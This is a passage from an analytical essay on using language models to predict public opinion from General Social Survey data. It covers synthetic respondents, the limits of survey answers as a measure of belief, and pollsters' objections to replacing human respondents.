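Even on this task, the language model only represents the questions, giving similar vectors to those with similar wording. The rest of the system has learned from survey answers how people respond to such questions. Some questions with similar vectors are about different subjects. For example, a question about legalizing marijuana is among the three closest to one on whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong, and answers to both probably depend on how permissive people are. But the question closest to the one on busing asks about making English the official language of the United States. Both ask whether people favor or oppose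 a policy, but liberals would tend to favor busing and oppose the language law, so the similar vectors could push a prediction in the wrong direction.

A baseline that represents each question only by the words in it would help isolate what the language model adds. Kim and Lee combined such word counts with matrix factorization, but they report results only for imputation and retrodiction. They also adapted Alpaca itself to the survey with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters. In one round of cross-validation, the AUC for unasked questions rose from 0.671 to at most 0.678. They trained on 200,000 answers, fewer than 2% of those available, so more training might have helped more.

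### What prompted models know about groups

A prompted model gets only a description of the person, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Its score is therefore a more direct test of what it has learned about the public. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether the description helps. They compared two open chat models' predictions with more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Adding personal traits to the prompt did not clearly improve predictions overall and often made them worse. Results for most questions barely changed, and much of the distortion came from a few questions and some underrepresented groups. A model can thus do fairly well by giving typical American answers, without using the traits correctly.

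Models can also overestimate how much people's traits determine their answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real European Social Survey participants in 28 countries and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. The study estimated the average answer of people with each set of traits. The traits explained 19.2% of the variance in real answers, so those answers had a correlation of $\sqrt{0.192} = 0.44$ with the averages. For synthetic answers, the correlation was 0.59 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 with GPT-5-mini, so they depended more on the traits than the real answers did.

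A model that always gave the exact average answer for each set of traits would have a correlation of 1. The models' answers were therefore too predictable from people's traits, yet often differed from what people with those traits typically say. Prompting the models repeatedly added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation that the traits leave unexplained.

The human answers also varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, or independent patterns of disagreement, compared with about five for the synthetic answers. Some of this gap is expected because random variation in people's answers raises the human figure. But other research also points to a problem with how models connect opinions. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) used 52 attitude questions to compare how strongly opinions go together in 28 language models and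 in the 2024 GSS. They concluded that the personas misrepresent how people's beliefs are connected.

### Survey answers and beliefs

Political scientists have long doubted that every survey answer expresses an opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same questions several times. Many changed sides, but the changes almost balanced out, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse found that such data could fit an extreme model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest have none and guess.

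Suppose 30 of 100 people firmly support a policy, 30 firmly oppose it and 40 answer by tossing a coin. Every survey will find about 50% support, and about 20 people will change their answers between two surveys. A model that predicts 50% each time gets the population share right, even though 40 of the 100 answers express no opinion.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers a less extreme explanation. Zaller and Feldman note that when people were asked the same question six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In their theory, most people are conflicted over most political issues and have no ready-made opinion as specific as the question, so they answer from whatever ideas are "at the top of their heads". People invited to discuss an issue in interviews regularly mention considerations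 on both sides.

A predicted probability of 0.7 that someone agrees could mean that 70% of people with similar answers are firm supporters and 30% are firm opponents. It could also mean that each of them would agree seven times out of ten, depending on what came to mind. AUC, calibration and the population share can be the same in both cases. Only a second interview can distinguish them, because everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 58% would in the second ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The GSS normally interviews each person once, so Kim and Lee's scores can't show which case is closer to the truth.

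People also sometimes answer survey questions to support their party or express who they are. A model that predicts these answers correctly is predicting what people tell an interviewer, which may be all a pollster needs, but it hasn't identified their private beliefs.

Survey answers are still meaningful. Kim and Lee cite research showing that many people hold firmly to their opinions, and the people in the test-retest study described earlier repeated 80% of their GSS answers after two weeks. Zaller later revised his theory, writing that it had overlooked less conventional attitudes that political leaders find hard to shape. How far a prediction describes a settled belief probably depends on the question. Researchers could use repeated interviews to compare a model's score on questions that people answer consistently with its score on the rest.

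### Two wordings of the marriage question

Small changes in wording can matter if people form many answers on the spot. When Kim and Lee replaced the vector for one version of the marriage question with the vector for the other, average predicted agreement was 37.35% for "have the right" and 27.93% for "should have the right".

Kim and Lee report that the 9.42-point difference is highly statistically significant, but the test shows only that the model's predictions differ consistently across respondents. All the predictions come from one model and one swap of vectors, so applying the swap to 68,846 people adds no evidence about how real people would react.

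The GSS never asked both versions in the same year, so there is no survey result to check the 9.42 points against. The training data also can't cleanly separate an effect of the wording from a change in opinion between the years each version appeared.

The direction of the difference is surprising. Kim and Lee describe "have the right" as a statement about existing rights and "should have the right" as one about what is morally right. More than half of the respondents took part before 2000, when no American state allowed same-sex marriage. At that time, someone who read the statements literally could have agreed that couples should have the right but disagreed that they had it. People may not read questions so literally, but it is hard to attribute the model's prediction to an understanding of the two statements.

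The word "should" may not be the only cause. In Kim and Lee's list of similar questions, the two items also have slightly different introductions, and one has the questionnaire letter "J." before the statement, although Kim and Lee say that the items differ only in that word. If Alpaca processed the texts as listed, these other differences could also have affected the vectors.

A better test would use split-ballot experiments, in which a survey randomly assigns different wordings to parts of the same sample. Researchers could hide the answers to both versions from the model, have it predict the difference, and compare its prediction with the real difference. They would need many such pairs, including some in which the wording made no difference.

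### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

A model can predict a binarized share perfectly and miss a major change in opinion. In this invented example, half of a policy's opponents and more become neutral:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Share coded as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Second survey | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Kim and Lee code "neither agree nor disagree" as 0. When they code agreement as 1, disagreement is also 0, so the data don't show a fall in opposition from 40% to 10% if the former opponents move to the middle answer. The data would show that fall on the 24 questions with this scale where they code disagreement as 1. People who choose the middle answer are therefore grouped with opponents on some questions and with supporters on others.

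The coding also treats strength of feeling inconsistently. On one scale, "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" all become 1, and only "never" becomes 0. On another, a "minor reason" counts the same as a "major reason". But when people rate national spending on something as "too little", "about right" or "too much", the last two both become 0, so someone who is satisfied counts the same as someone who wants cuts.

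Kim and Lee checked whether questions with a middle option are harder to predict and found no systematic difference in AUC between scales with an odd and an even number of options. This is reassuring about the task's difficulty, but it doesn't show how much information the coding removes. They recommend the method mainly for issues with two clear sides, such as abortion or same-sex marriage.

Many surveys also let people answer "don't know", which is often the clearest sign of whether they have an opinion. Kim and Lee exclude these answers. Prompted models give opinions when people wouldn't. In Verasight's first test, as quoted by FlowingData, about 3% of people answered "don't know" on approval of President Trump or the generic ballot, but the models almost never did.

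### New subjects

As Kim and Lee caution, their score for unasked questions doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on subjects the GSS has never covered, such as K-pop.

They have some evidence on how much the model needs closely related questions. They repeated the tests while hiding between 10% and 90% of the data. Scores for imputation and retrodiction generally fell as more data was hidden, but the pattern was less consistent for unasked questions. When 90% of questions are hidden, a near-duplicate of a hidden question is usually hidden too, so if near-duplicates explained most of the score on unasked questions, that score should have fallen steadily. The lack of a clear decline is weak evidence that near-duplicates don't explain most of it, though scores on this task also vary between rounds, which could hide a decline.

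A stronger test would hide every question on a subject, such as religion, in every year and measure how accuracy changes with each hidden question's similarity to the closest remaining question. Kim and Lee's regression uses a question's average similarity to all other GSS questions, which can be low even when the training data contains a close match.

Kim and Lee hope that language models can help with new subjects because the models' training text contains much public discussion. This may help a model recognize what an argument is about and which groups take part in it. But the people who post about a subject are not a random sample of the public. Kim and Lee make the same objection to estimates of public opinion based on social media and web searches, and they say researchers must check those estimates against surveys.

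Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association of American pollsters. They tell researchers not to assume that good performance in one use will carry over to another, or that past performance will continue.

### Predicting a change and explaining it

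A model can predict a trend without any information about its cause. Suppose 20% of an older generation and 80% of a younger one support a policy. If the older generation shrinks from 70% to 40% of the population, total support rises from 38% to 56%, although nobody has changed their mind. Total support would rise by the same amount if the generations kept their original sizes and support grew by 18 points in each. A model that predicts 38% and then 56% gets the same score in both cases. But a campaigner would need to know which one happened, because persuasion can't explain the first.

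The numbers that represent a year in Kim and Lee's model may reflect a recession or a pandemic, but nothing in them identifies the event or its effects. The model has no such numbers for a year in which nobody has answered the survey, so it can't predict next year's results before people have taken part. In Kim and Lee's forecasting test, the model predicts a question's results in a later year using other answers from that year.

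A reliable pattern is enough for filling gaps in the record, but it may not be enough for predicting how people would react to a new law, argument or event, which could change the pattern.

Experiments can test this ability directly. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that how a question framed an issue changed support for a policy in two of the four issue areas he studied. A model could predict the results of new experiments of this kind before anyone runs them. Researchers would then score the predicted difference between the randomly assigned groups.

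A model can predict each share closely and still get the difference between them wrong. If 47% agree under one frame and 53% under another, a model that predicts 50% for both is off by only 3 points each time but misses the entire 6-point effect.

The test also needs experiments in which the frame has no effect. If the real effects in four issue areas are 0, 0, 10 and 10 points, predicting 5 points every time gives an average error of 5 points, and so does predicting no effect. To beat both, a model has to identify which arguments change people's answers. Success wouldn't prove that the model represents the causes correctly, because it could have learned from reports of similar experiments. Success on arguments unlike those in earlier experiments would be stronger evidence.

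### Are personal opinions less personal than they seem?

Kim and Lee write that their model's success suggests personal opinion "may not be as personal as it seems", because people's opinions are embedded in their social contexts. Their evidence supports part of this. The model can predict a person's answer from their other answers only because many people combine opinions in similar ways.

But we can't tell from patterns among a person's opinions where those opinions came from. People might hold similar sets of opinions because of their families, churches and news sources, or because similar experiences and values lead them to similar conclusions. Testing the social explanation would require data on respondents' social circles, or on how opinions change when those circles do.

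The pooled AUC also exaggerates how predictable individuals are, since predicting the popular answers raises it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, people's traits left about four fifths of the variance in their answers unexplained. Some of that variance is random, some could come from social influences that the traits don't capture, and the rest may be personal opinion.

### Why pollsters still ask people

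Rothschild and colleagues object to replacing survey respondents with models, and greater accuracy wouldn't resolve their objection. They write that a synthetic answer is a model's approximation of what a person might say, while a survey directly observes what people do say. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because no people have been sampled. They also report no consensus on when, if ever, synthetic answers can replace survey responses without changing what researchers are measuring.

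They don't reject every use of synthetic answers, which can help to find faulty instructions or confusing questions before a survey begins. Using them to fill gaps is riskier, especially when a model has to infer changes over time or the views of groups with few real respondents. Kim and Lee's retrodictions are better grounded than most synthetic answers, because real people from the relevant year answered other questions. But the GSS has no answers to its same-sex marriage question from anywhere near the 1970s.

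Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is, and isn't, using AI*, sets out a stricter rule for the center's own surveys. Real people answer them, and the center doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, though it does allow AI to help write code and sort written answers into categories. Smith found errors in synthetic respondents' answers to new polls, so the center's commitment to accuracy would be enough to justify the rule at present.

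NORC, the research organization that conducts the GSS, also argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that high-quality human data are essential to trustworthy research. But its researchers see value in work like Kim and Lee's. In *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research*, Lerner (2024) welcomes using old surveys to fill gaps in past trends, with same-sex marriage as his example. He is more doubtful about predicting future trends or testing new questions on a model. He argues that when several parts of a person's identity interact, models tend to give an answer that is generally true but lose the inconsistencies of real people.

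These organizations conduct surveys or represent people who do, so they have an interest in the outcome. The AAPOR task force also included researchers from Microsoft and Meta. Kim and Lee raise some of the same concerns. They note that a model might reveal opinions that people chose not to share, and that predicting people's opinions without their consent could infringe on their autonomy. They also advise against using the predictions directly for high-stakes decisions.

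Researchers also have a practical reason to keep surveying people. If predictions replaced the survey, Kim and Lee's model would have no new answers to train on, and researchers could not tell whether public opinion had moved away from the model's predictions.

Researchers will be most tempted to replace interviews with synthetic answers where interviews cost the most. Online panels are still fairly cheap, so synthetic answers save little money on surveys of the general public. They could save much more on surveys of hard-to-reach groups, but Rothschild and colleagues expect them to be less accurate for those groups.
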